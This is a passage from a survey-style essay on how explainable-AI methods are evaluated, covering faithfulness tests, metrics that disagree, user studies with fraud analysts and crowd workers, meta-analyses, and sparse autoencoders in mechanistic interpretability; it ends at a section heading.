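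Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as a search for changes to the model or data that leave the explanation unchanged. They would reject a method only if the task requires the explanation to reflect such a change. The postcode example shows why they need that condition. If a lender switches from a formula based on income to one based on postcode, the correlated attributions both stay at 2.5. An auditor who wants to know what the formula uses should reject a method that misses the switch, but an auditor who cares only about real applicants' scores has no reason to, because those scores have not changed.

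### Explanations that "make sense"

The last check in the template that Hancox-Li and Kumar described is to look at some explanations and confirm that they make sense. Adebayo and colleagues tested how reliable this check is for images by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines. The edge detector uses no training data and no information about the network, yet its output looked strikingly similar to the maps from some saliency methods. So a person who expects the explanation of "bird" to highlight a bird will be satisfied with a drawing of its outline.

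A faithful explanation can also fail this check. Suppose the bank's model has learned from faulty records that people with long credit histories default more often. A faithful explanation would show that the refused applicant's short history lowered her predicted risk, and a loan officer would think the explanation method was wrong. An unfaithful method would pass if it showed her short history raising her risk, as the officer expected.

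In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33% of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing and that the authors may have picked for that reason, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation. The anecdotal share was falling and the quantitative share was rising slightly. The reviewers did not read appendices, so they may have missed some tests.

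A quantitative test does not necessarily measure faithfulness, however. Nauta and colleagues sorted the quantitative tests by the property they measure. One of the two most common properties was coherence, their word for agreement with what people already know and believe. Tests of coherence therefore measure plausibility. For example, a researcher might calculate how much of a saliency map falls inside a box that somebody drew around the bird. This is more systematic than showing a few chosen pictures, but it still measures plausibility. Correctness, their term for faithfulness, was tested less often than coherence. The 56% in the newer survey suggests that faithfulness tests have become more common since 2020, although the two surveys used different conferences and different questions.

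People who use explanations at work also judge them by what they expect to see. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had checked the explanations in a recent project, allowing several answers each. About 44% compared them with expert knowledge, 35% used quantitative metrics, and 24% had either not checked faithfulness or had assumed it because the results matched their expectations. When asked about difficulties, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, which was one of the two most common answers.

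### When explanation methods disagree

People who apply several methods to one prediction often get different explanations, which Krishna and colleagues call the disagreement problem. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees minded when methods named different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

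Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens, using six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. The amount of disagreement varied a great deal:

- On records of criminal defendants with seven features, some pairs of methods agreed closely, but for 10 of the 15 pairs there were several defendants whose features the two methods ranked in partly opposite orders.
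- On German loan applications with 20 features, disagreement was generally stronger.
- On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 top words in the same position.
- On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and a related method, SmoothGrad, ranked individual pixels with a correlation of 0.001.

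Some of this disagreement is expected, because two methods that answer different questions should give different answers, as they did in the earlier example (5 and 0 from one, 2.5 and 2.5 from the other). But a data scientist who sees both charts still has to pick one. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input in only 7%. They mostly gave three kinds of reasons: one method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), one explanation matched their intuition better (32%), or LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for data in tables (23%). Axioms evidently influenced at least one participant, who preferred Integrated Gradients because of its "paper and axioms".

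The paper reports that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This figure is based on the 14 people who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer and two suggested using a metric. The larger survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had similar results. Its respondents mostly chose methods because they were easy to use or well documented (53%) or popular (47%), and only 29% mentioned rigorous research.

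*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would make things less confusing for data scientists, but it changes the model to suit the explanations. In the postcode example, the lender could remove the disagreement by switching from a formula that ignores the postcode to one that adds 5 times income and 5 times the postcode. Every real applicant would keep the same score, and both ways of replacing features would now give 2.5 for income and 2.5 for the postcode.

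Krishna and colleagues hoped that better metrics would let people tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones, but the metrics also disagree with each other. Hancox-Li and four colleagues wrote a workshop paper on this problem in 2023, and Shanklin and colleagues cite it as evidence that an explanation can score as faithful on one metric and unfaithful on another.

### Do the scores predict usefulness?

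Several groups have collected tests into shared suites, so that anyone can score a method the same way. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) takes its faithfulness tests from one such suite, the software package Quantus, including a test scored from −1 to 1. Other researchers create artificial data, so that they know which features matter. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) combines artificial data with two well-known public datasets, one of them about credit, and finds that no attribution method is best under all conditions.

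Artificial data comes closest to providing a correct answer to test explanations against, but the researchers know only how they made the data, and the model may have learned something else. Nauta and colleagues recommend checking that the model is almost perfectly accurate, but this check would not help in the postcode town. If the researchers generated outcomes from income, a model could still predict them perfectly from the postcode alone, and the benchmark would then score a faithful explanation as wrong.

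Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, thinks researchers are wrong to blame such difficulties on the lack of a correct answer to compare with. He argues that the true causal model of the system is that answer, and proves that this model is necessary and sufficient for answering six basic questions about data, models and decisions. The proof is less helpful than it sounds, because he defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives. Causal knowledge would help applicants, but a bank rarely has it, and Karimi accepts that it is hard to get.

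Even a test that measures faithfulness well may not predict whether an explanation helps anyone. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, directly compared test scores with usefulness to people. They scored eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ mainly in how they fill in missing features, on standard tests. Then 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with the explanations in front of them and rated how clear each explanation was and how confident they felt.

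The version with the best average score on the deletion test got the worst ratings for clarity, and the version with the best insertion score got the second worst. The version rated clearest tied for the lowest insertion score. With only eight versions, this pattern could be partly luck, so the researchers also compared scores and ratings case by case, adjusting for case difficulty and analyst experience. None of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which researchers generally assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence.

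Clarity and confidence are not the same as usefulness, and a faithful account of a complicated model might well be confusing. The study could not show which scores predict better decisions, because no version reliably improved the analysts' accuracy. It is stronger evidence against treating a high score as a sign that people will benefit than against using the tests to measure faithfulness. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping the tests for debugging. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reached a similar result for pictures. Across three practical scenarios, faithfulness scores poorly predicted how much an explanation helped people, and the relation may even have been slightly negative.

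### Whether to have benchmarks at all

Hancox-Li and Kumar advise researchers to use benchmarks for explanations "with extreme caution" or not at all. They argue that benchmarks impose one standard on people with different needs, steer new methods in a few directions, and may favour some groups' interests over others'. They say that even organisers of machine-learning competitions admit that chasing a fixed metric eventually becomes meaningless. They prefer tests with real users, problems and data, though they accept that this makes methods harder to compare across settings.

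Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this a serious drawback. They complain that explanation research produces methods before it has goals or criteria, so its results do not accumulate. They disagree with people who expect trial and error to produce good theory eventually, as those people think it is doing in deep learning, the branch of machine learning based on large neural networks. Deep learning could wait for its theory, they argue, because benchmarks showed everyone that its predictions were improving. Explanation research has no comparable sign of progress. A researcher who tests a method with 20 loan officers at one bank may learn a lot about that bank, but the next researcher cannot easily tell whether a different method would have done better.

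Judging by the surveys, most people would keep choosing methods that are popular and easy to install if they avoided benchmarks, rather than evaluate explanations in context. *AGOP-IxG* warns that choosing a method by reputation can lead to explanations that sound plausible but are inaccurate, which matters when people use them to contest a decision.

Still, the two sides are closer than they seem. Moshkovitz and colleagues would judge explanations by their value for particular tasks, such as debugging or auditing, and do not want one universal score either. Shared tests have been most convincing when they ruled something out, as when Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps barely depend on the network. They are least convincing when used to rank methods, because the winner can depend on how the test replaces a missing feature. A benchmark for one stated purpose would let people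 who share that purpose build on each other's results, and others could ignore it.

Shanklin and colleagues show how far an explanation's purpose can determine the way it is computed, using the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse. The law requires a notice to state the principal reasons for the refusal, and under the official interpretation these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, comparing the applicant with someone the bank would approve. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the comparison should be with someone who only just qualifies, because the notice should help the applicant see where she fell short. The official interpretation gives a similar comparison as an example. The bank's researchers allowed for this option but illustrated their procedure with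 a much stronger applicant.

The purpose does not settle how to treat features that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model that adds 4 points of risk if an applicant has both a short credit history and a high balance relative to her credit limit, 3 points for late payments, and 2.5 for recent credit checks. Shapley values give the short history and the high balance 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the credit checks. But correcting the balance alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed problems. If the lender had recorded her balance wrongly, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

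## The user study: how often, with whom and on what task

To find out whether a refusal notice would lead an applicant to check her recorded balance, researchers would have to show the notice to people and see what they do. Most papers that propose an explanation method report no test with people, and estimates of the share that do report one range from under 1% to about 20%.

### Counting the papers

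The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 that mention explainable or interpretable AI in the title or abstract. They narrowed these to 253 by searching for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read all 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested something with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

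That figure is a lower bound, because the second search covered only titles and abstracts and so missed every paper that mentions its participants only in the main text. The search terms also left out "user study", probably the most common name for such a test. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine studies in ten, the share would still be only 7%. But the 18,254 papers presumably include many that apply an existing method rather than propose one.

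Another review confirms that Suh and colleagues' count of 128 is too low. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, searched three databases in July 2022, earlier than Suh and colleagues, and found 206 papers with user studies of AI explanations.

Nauta and colleagues counted only conference papers that introduced an explanation method, which makes their sample narrower and more relevant. About one in five of those 312 papers, the latest from 2020, evaluated the method with users.

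| Papers counted | How the reviewers found tests with people | Share with a test |
|---|---|---|
| 18,254 that mention explainable AI (Suh and colleagues) | Searched titles and abstracts, then read the matches | 0.7% |
| 237 of those that also use user-testing phrases (Suh and colleagues) | Read the papers | 54% |
| 312 that introduce a method at 12 conferences (Nauta and colleagues) | Read the papers, without appendices | About 20% |

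The 11% in the later survey of 617 papers does not necessarily mean that user studies have become rarer since 2020, because that survey covered fewer conferences and used a language model to classify the papers. A reasonable estimate is that between 10% and 20% of papers presenting a new method at a leading conference include a user study.

Only 54% of the papers whose abstracts used terms from user testing had tested their method with anyone. In the rest, some researchers called their method explainable by design and saw no need for a test, while others compared its output with labels that people had supplied earlier.

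Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases for evaluations with users and narrowed the results to 274 papers on healthcare. On closer reading, 84 of these contained no user study. Another 39 did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 had unsuitable participants, such as people without medical training who assessed a system for predicting breast cancer. In 19 more, the researchers had only simulated the AI. After these and other exclusions, 82 studies remained.

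Even a paper that passes such a filter may contain a poor test. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. In some studies, participants answered little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the system was explainable. In others, they chose between the new explanation and a plainly bad one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

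### Guessing what the AI will say

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a ranking of evaluations that many later researchers use. Application-grounded evaluation ranks highest. It is a test under the conditions of an intended use, with the real users, task, data and measure of success. For the bank, this would mean loan officers deciding real applications, with the bank's losses as the measure. Tests in which ordinary people do a simplified task rank second, and tests with no people, such as the deletion test, rank lowest.

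Many studies of the middle kind use a proxy task, a simplified substitute for the real one. Typically, participants see a loan applicant's record and an explanation, and guess whether the model refused her. Researchers like the task because anyone can do it and the right answer is known. But loan officers don't have to guess the model's decision, because it is on their screen. Many studies also rely on participants' own reports of how much they trust the system or how well they understand it. These reports can be misleading, since the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted charts that few of them could describe.

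In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether proxy tasks or subjective measures predict how people perform on the actual task. They showed crowd workers 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

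In the proxy task, 183 people guessed what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw the answer alone, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct guesses about the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
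| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the decision task, they preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, even though it left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes, so a team that went by preference there would have chosen it. A team that ran only the proxy task would have found no difference in performance.

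Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference. People have to study the explanation to do the proxy task, but they can judge a meal by glancing at the AI's answer. A follow-up supports this. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task.

The decision task still differed from real life, since the AI was invented and the crowd workers had nothing at stake in the meals. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. These show that a researcher needs a reason to rely on proxy tasks and preferences, though one topic and two kinds of explanation are too few to show that such measures always mislead. The experiment also supports giving explanations, since people were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with the AI's answer alone,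 and 74% with an explanation as well.

### Three analysts look for fraud

Application-grounded studies are rare, and even a study with experts can fail to isolate the effect of the explanations. In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues tested a system with SHAP explanations on five anaesthetists, who had to anticipate when a patient's oxygen would run low. The doctors did better with the system than without it, but the researchers did not test the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may account for all of the improvement.

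In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) designed their experiment to separate the two. They worked with an online retailer whose model scores each purchase for the risk of fraud. Human analysts review the purchases with middling scores, and three of these analysts took part. They first judged 200 purchases from the transaction data alone. For the next 200, they also had the model's score. They then judged 300 purchases with each of three feature attribution methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter, which works only on models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most important features, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

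| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 |

The researchers had picked equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, so the analysts with the score did about as well as random guessing. Explanations recovered between 5 and 9 points of the lost accuracy. Jesus and colleagues reported this as an improvement but noted that it was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. The analysts were most accurate when they saw no output from the model.

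Several of the same researchers then repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, who saw purchases that were new to them. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, thought the first version had departed too far from the analysts' normal work, and made these changes:

- About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, the actual rate among those that analysts review.
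- Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- Each condition had 500 purchases.
- Two placebo conditions showed fake explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
- Money replaced accuracy as the main measure.

The last change needs some arithmetic. The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue that wrong decisions lose as a share of what perfect decisions would bring in:

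$$\mathrm{PDR}=\frac{\sum_{\text{blocked, legitimate}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{\text{approved, fraudulent}}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{legitimate}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

Here *vᵢ* is the value of purchase *i*. A satisfied customer later spends about *λ* = 3 times that value, so an honest $100 purchase is worth $400 to the retailer. If an analyst blocks it, the retailer has a 50% chance (*β*) of losing the sale and a 10% chance (*δ*) of losing the later business, for an expected loss of $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs *α* = 3 times its value, or $300.

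Suppose an analyst reviews ten purchases of $100 each, one of them fraudulent, and makes a single mistake. Her accuracy is 90% whether she blocks an honest customer or approves the fraud, but the first mistake gives a regret of 80/3,600, or 2.2%, and the second gives 300/3,600, or 8.3%. Accuracy is also misleading because, with 15% fraud, someone who approved everything without looking would be right about 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition.

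| What the analysts saw | Regret (lower is better) | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions | Passed to a senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 2.6% |
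| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts much faster, by an average of 28 seconds. Much of that saving seems to come from their asking for help less often. The researchers added ten minutes for every purchase passed to a senior colleague, and if the averages include that penalty, it accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. None of the three explanation methods significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by 16 and 14 seconds. The random features did about as well as the real explanations.

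LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but the worst regret, though its regret did not differ significantly from the others'. Analysts using LIME blocked fewer honest customers but missed more fraud than they did with the score alone, and missed fraud matters more to the retailer. The ranking depends on the costs, which the researchers estimated after the experiment from transaction records and conversations with the analysts.

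The analysts were still more confident with explanations. They gave their decisions the top confidence rating 12% of the time with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with real explanations. LIME produced the most confidence, though it had the worst regret. The analysts rated the placebos far lower for quality of information, but their decisions with them were no worse. A researcher who looked only at these ratings would have concluded that the real explanations were working.

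### How far to trust the fraud results

Amarasinghe and colleagues present their findings as drastically different from those of the first study, and their findings about the model's score are. The score cut accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by nearly 6 in 2022. So much changed between the studies that nobody can say which change caused the difference. The findings on explanations are closer than the second paper suggests. It states that explanations produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy in the first study, but the first paper states the opposite. Neither study found a significant gain from explanations over the score alone.

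A user study can also miss a benefit that exists. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, recalculated the analysts' regret with margins of error and found a range of 6.8% to 11.2% for the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. These ranges are wide enough that explanations could have saved the retailer a percentage point without the study detecting it.

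The study had only three participants, who were all the analysts the retailer had, and their habits may not be typical. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order: the data, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. By the end they had had more practice at the task and at ignoring explanations, which could be why they were faster with random features than with SHAP. Practice cannot easily explain the confidence ratings, however, because confidence fell again when the analysts reached the placebos.

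Interviews afterwards showed that the three worked differently. One carefully checked each explanation against the data and expected to get faster as trust grew. Another stopped reading explanations that made no sense, and sped up as a result. The participants said they would have liked to know whether the highlighted features matched the team's past decisions, and how accurate earlier explanations had been. Unlike their normal work, the experiment gave them no regular feedback on their mistakes, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth reading.

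Two further studies make the result more believable. Martin and colleagues replaced the analysts with machine-learning models trained to spot fraud from the same information, and compared models that received explanations with one that did not. None of the explanation methods gave a significant advantage. Simulated users can only show whether an explanation contains usable information, since a person may overlook what a program finds. The larger study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found no reliable gain in accuracy.

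All of this evidence concerns feature attributions shown to experts who already know what fraud looks like, mostly for purchases the model is unsure about. It reveals little about a refused applicant, who does not have to judge anyone's creditworthiness and wants to know what to do next.

### Who the participants are

Most user studies have more than three participants but are less careful about who they are. Of the 206 studies that Peters and Carman reviewed, 99 did not report which country or region the participants came from. Among the 107 that did:

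- 87 had only Western participants, 11 had a mixture, and 9 had only non-Western participants.
- 53 included people from the United States, far more than the 13 that included people from Britain, which came second.
- 75 stated at least one conclusion as if it held for people or users in general. In 63 of these 75, all the participants were Western.

Studies with broad conclusions did not have more varied samples than the rest. The reviewers applied a strict standard, counting a paper as overgeneralising if it contained even one unqualified sentence such as "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should". Of the 206 papers, 193 showed no awareness that culture might affect the results, although many authors would probably say their broad claims were only about their own participants. Peters and Carman also examined 34 literature reviews, and 32 of them did not mention that most participants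 were Western.

This matters if people in different cultures want different explanations from a machine. Psychologists have found that, when explaining other people's behaviour, participants in the United States tended to point to character, attitudes or beliefs, while participants in countries such as India, Korea and China more often pointed to social norms, the difficulty of the task or economic circumstances. Peters and Carman give the example of a nurse helping a patient. One observer might say that she wants to help, and another that looking after patients is her role. Peters and Carman suspect that explanations of AI may work similarly. A feature attribution describes what went on inside the model, which may not satisfy people who usually look for causes in rules and circumstances. In the loan case, they might ask first about the bank's lending limit, which an attribution leaves out.

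Peters and Carman admit that they are guessing when they move from explanations of people to explanations of software. None of the 206 studies compared the two kinds of explanation across cultures. Even if the guess is wrong, this gap in the evidence remains, and it affects favourable and unfavourable results alike. For example, nobody knows whether American crowd workers' preference for ingredient lists would hold in Seoul.

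### Averaging over many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it can make up for some of the weaknesses of small ones. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), which proposes valuing explanations by the decisions they improve, cites one as covering "370 studies" and finding no significant benefit from explanations. That meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, not 370 studies. An effect size is a single measured difference, and one experiment with several conditions can supply many.

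Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference as a multiple of the spread between individual results. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 of that spread, but worse than the better of the two alone, person or AI, by 0.23. In one experiment in the collection, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so people must have overruled the AI too often when it was right. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

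Experiments that provided explanations did not have significantly better results than experiments that did not, although in principle an explanation should help people see when to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how to divide the work between people and AI.

That advice goes further than the evidence supports. The comparison is mostly between separate experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and systems, and those differences could hide a modest benefit. The comparison also groups every kind of explanation together, good and bad.

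A newer analysis by the same team points the other way. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI (systems that produce text or images), and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People gained more from working with AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The gain is measured against people working without AI, so this analysis has the same weakness as the anaesthetists' study: the AI itself may account for the benefit attributed to the explanation. The researchers also tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, and describe this part of their work as exploratory. Explanations from generative AI are probably often written in sentences, so the result may not apply to lists of feature scores.

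Together, the experiments give no good reason to expect that adding an explanation will or won't improve decisions. The meals experiment found a benefit, but the fraud experiments did not. To find out whether a particular explanation helps, a designer will have to test it on the task it is for.

### What people cannot judge

More user studies would not answer every question about explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people's opinions should play no part in deciding whether an explanation is faithful. People who need an explanation do not know how the model reached its answer, so they have nothing to compare the explanation with. They can only report whether it convinces them, which is plausibility. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant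 will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of the reasons for it, may act on those reasons.

A user study can reward false explanations even when it measures performance instead of opinion. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and doubt the others, so they make better decisions. Yet every explanation is false, because nothing the system highlights played any part in producing its answer.

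A placebo condition would not reveal this system's flaw. Its explanations would outperform random ones because they contain information about whether the answer is right, even though they don't show how the model reached it. The system might satisfy an analyst who only wants to catch fraud, but not a refused applicant, who could spend a year repairing a part of her record that the model had ignored.

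*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, still divides the evaluation of explanations into plausibility and faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because a convincing explanation benefits whoever gives it. Breiman's money managers, for example, used simple trees to keep their clients happy.

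Nauta and colleagues collect other objections to user studies. Participants tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises a method that accurately describes a complicated model. Results are hard to compare between studies. Crowd workers often earn very little. Testing an idea on users too early can also lead researchers to drop it before anyone has worked out how to present it. These are reasons to choose the timing and participants carefully, and most apply less to experts doing their own jobs.

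The proxy task can also be used to test faithfulness, which is a better use than the one Buçinca and colleagues criticised. If people can predict what a model will do with new cases after reading its explanations, the explanations must have told them something true about its behaviour. This test does not rely on people's ratings of the explanations. The invented text classifier's explanations would fail it, because random words do not help people predict the classifier's next answer. The test cannot show that explanations would help people make better decisions.

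| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A computer alters the input or the model | The explanation matches the model in the respect tested | Whether anyone understands it or benefits |
| People rate the explanation | They find it clear or convincing | Whether it is faithful, and whether it improves decisions |
| People predict the model's output on new cases | It conveys something true about the model's behaviour | Whether they would use it when deciding for themselves |
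| Real users do the real task, with and without the explanation | Providing it improves their decisions | Whether its content matters, and whether it is faithful |
| The same, with a placebo explanation for comparison | Its content helps | Whether it is faithful |

Which tests in the table a method needs to pass depends on the claims made for it. A retailer that wants fewer losses could rely on the last two. A bank that offers explanations so that applicants can contest its decisions needs a test of faithfulness and a test with applicants, because the explanations have to be true and applicants have to be able to act on them.

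## Research on the insides of language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is research on how it computes these predictions. For example, a language model given "A B A B A" can predict "B", and researchers traced part of this ability to components that attend to whatever followed an earlier "A". This finding doesn't help a refused loan applicant, and it isn't obvious that such research follows the recipe.

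*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that concern about AI safety motivates many studies in the field. Researchers hope to detect and control dangerous behaviour, such as deception, that ordinary testing misses, but the survey says it is unclear whether current methods can do this. The person who needs help is now a developer deciding whether a model is safe, rather than a loan applicant, but the methods can fall just as far short of what that person needs.

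### A community apart

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers. He wanted to distinguish their work from saliency maps, which were attracting growing criticism, including from Adebayo and colleagues. A 2021 definition compared the work to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code, but neither this comparison nor the contrast with saliency maps specifies who would read the code.

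The early work was on networks that classify images. In 2021 the series turned to language models. Other researchers had been studying the insides of these models since at least 2016 and had held their own workshop since 2018. Many of the newcomers had trained outside language research, or outside machine learning, and came because they thought language models might threaten humanity's existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, which the older group seldom read. Some newcomers opposed academic publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

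According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers often reinvented existing methods and repeated old arguments. The older group had used probes, small classifiers that check whether a model's internal numbers contain information such as a word's part of speech. They had learned that without proper baselines, a probe could seem to extract more from random numbers than from a trained model's. Saphra and Wiegreffe both published in the older tradition, so their account is partly one side's history, but the importance of baselines came up again a few years later.

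"Mechanistic" can now mean research on causal mechanisms, any research that looks inside a model, anything this community produces, or all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe think researchers from the older group adopted the label partly because that was where the students and grant money were. In 2026, Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, described the scattered communities as increasingly converging under the term.

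### What a sparse autoencoder counts as a feature

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that the model has more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so it stores them as overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the patterns. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard form:

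$$z=\sigma(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the activation and *z* is a much longer list, with one entry for each "feature", perhaps 131,000 in all. The function *σ* sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The second equation tries to rebuild the activation from the few entries that are left. Training adjusts the weights *W*, the offsets *b* and the thresholds to minimise

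$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that adds *λ* for every active feature. Features are defined as whatever makes the sum of these terms small. Another language model usually names them afterwards by reading the texts that activate each feature and writing a short description.

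The formula includes no user and no use, and this affects which features it finds. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the text is about a loan of any kind, and the second is 1 if it is about a mortgage. Two sets of features can rebuild these activations perfectly:

| Text | Activation | Active features, set A | Active features, set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loan | (1, 0) | "loan" | "loan other than a mortgage" |
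| Mortgage | (1, 1) | "loan" and "mortgage" | "mortgage loan" |
| Total penalty | | 3*λ* | 2*λ* |

Training selects set B because its loss is lower. But someone browsing set B's features would probably see car loans and student loans activating the first feature, label it "loan", and miss every mortgage. Researchers call this problem feature absorption. An auditor who wants to find all texts about loans needs set A, but the training objective doesn't account for that.

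Shapley's axioms define a contribution in much the same way, but they at least allow only one answer. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that sparse autoencoders "trained on the same data learn different features". In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

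### Prompting beats steering

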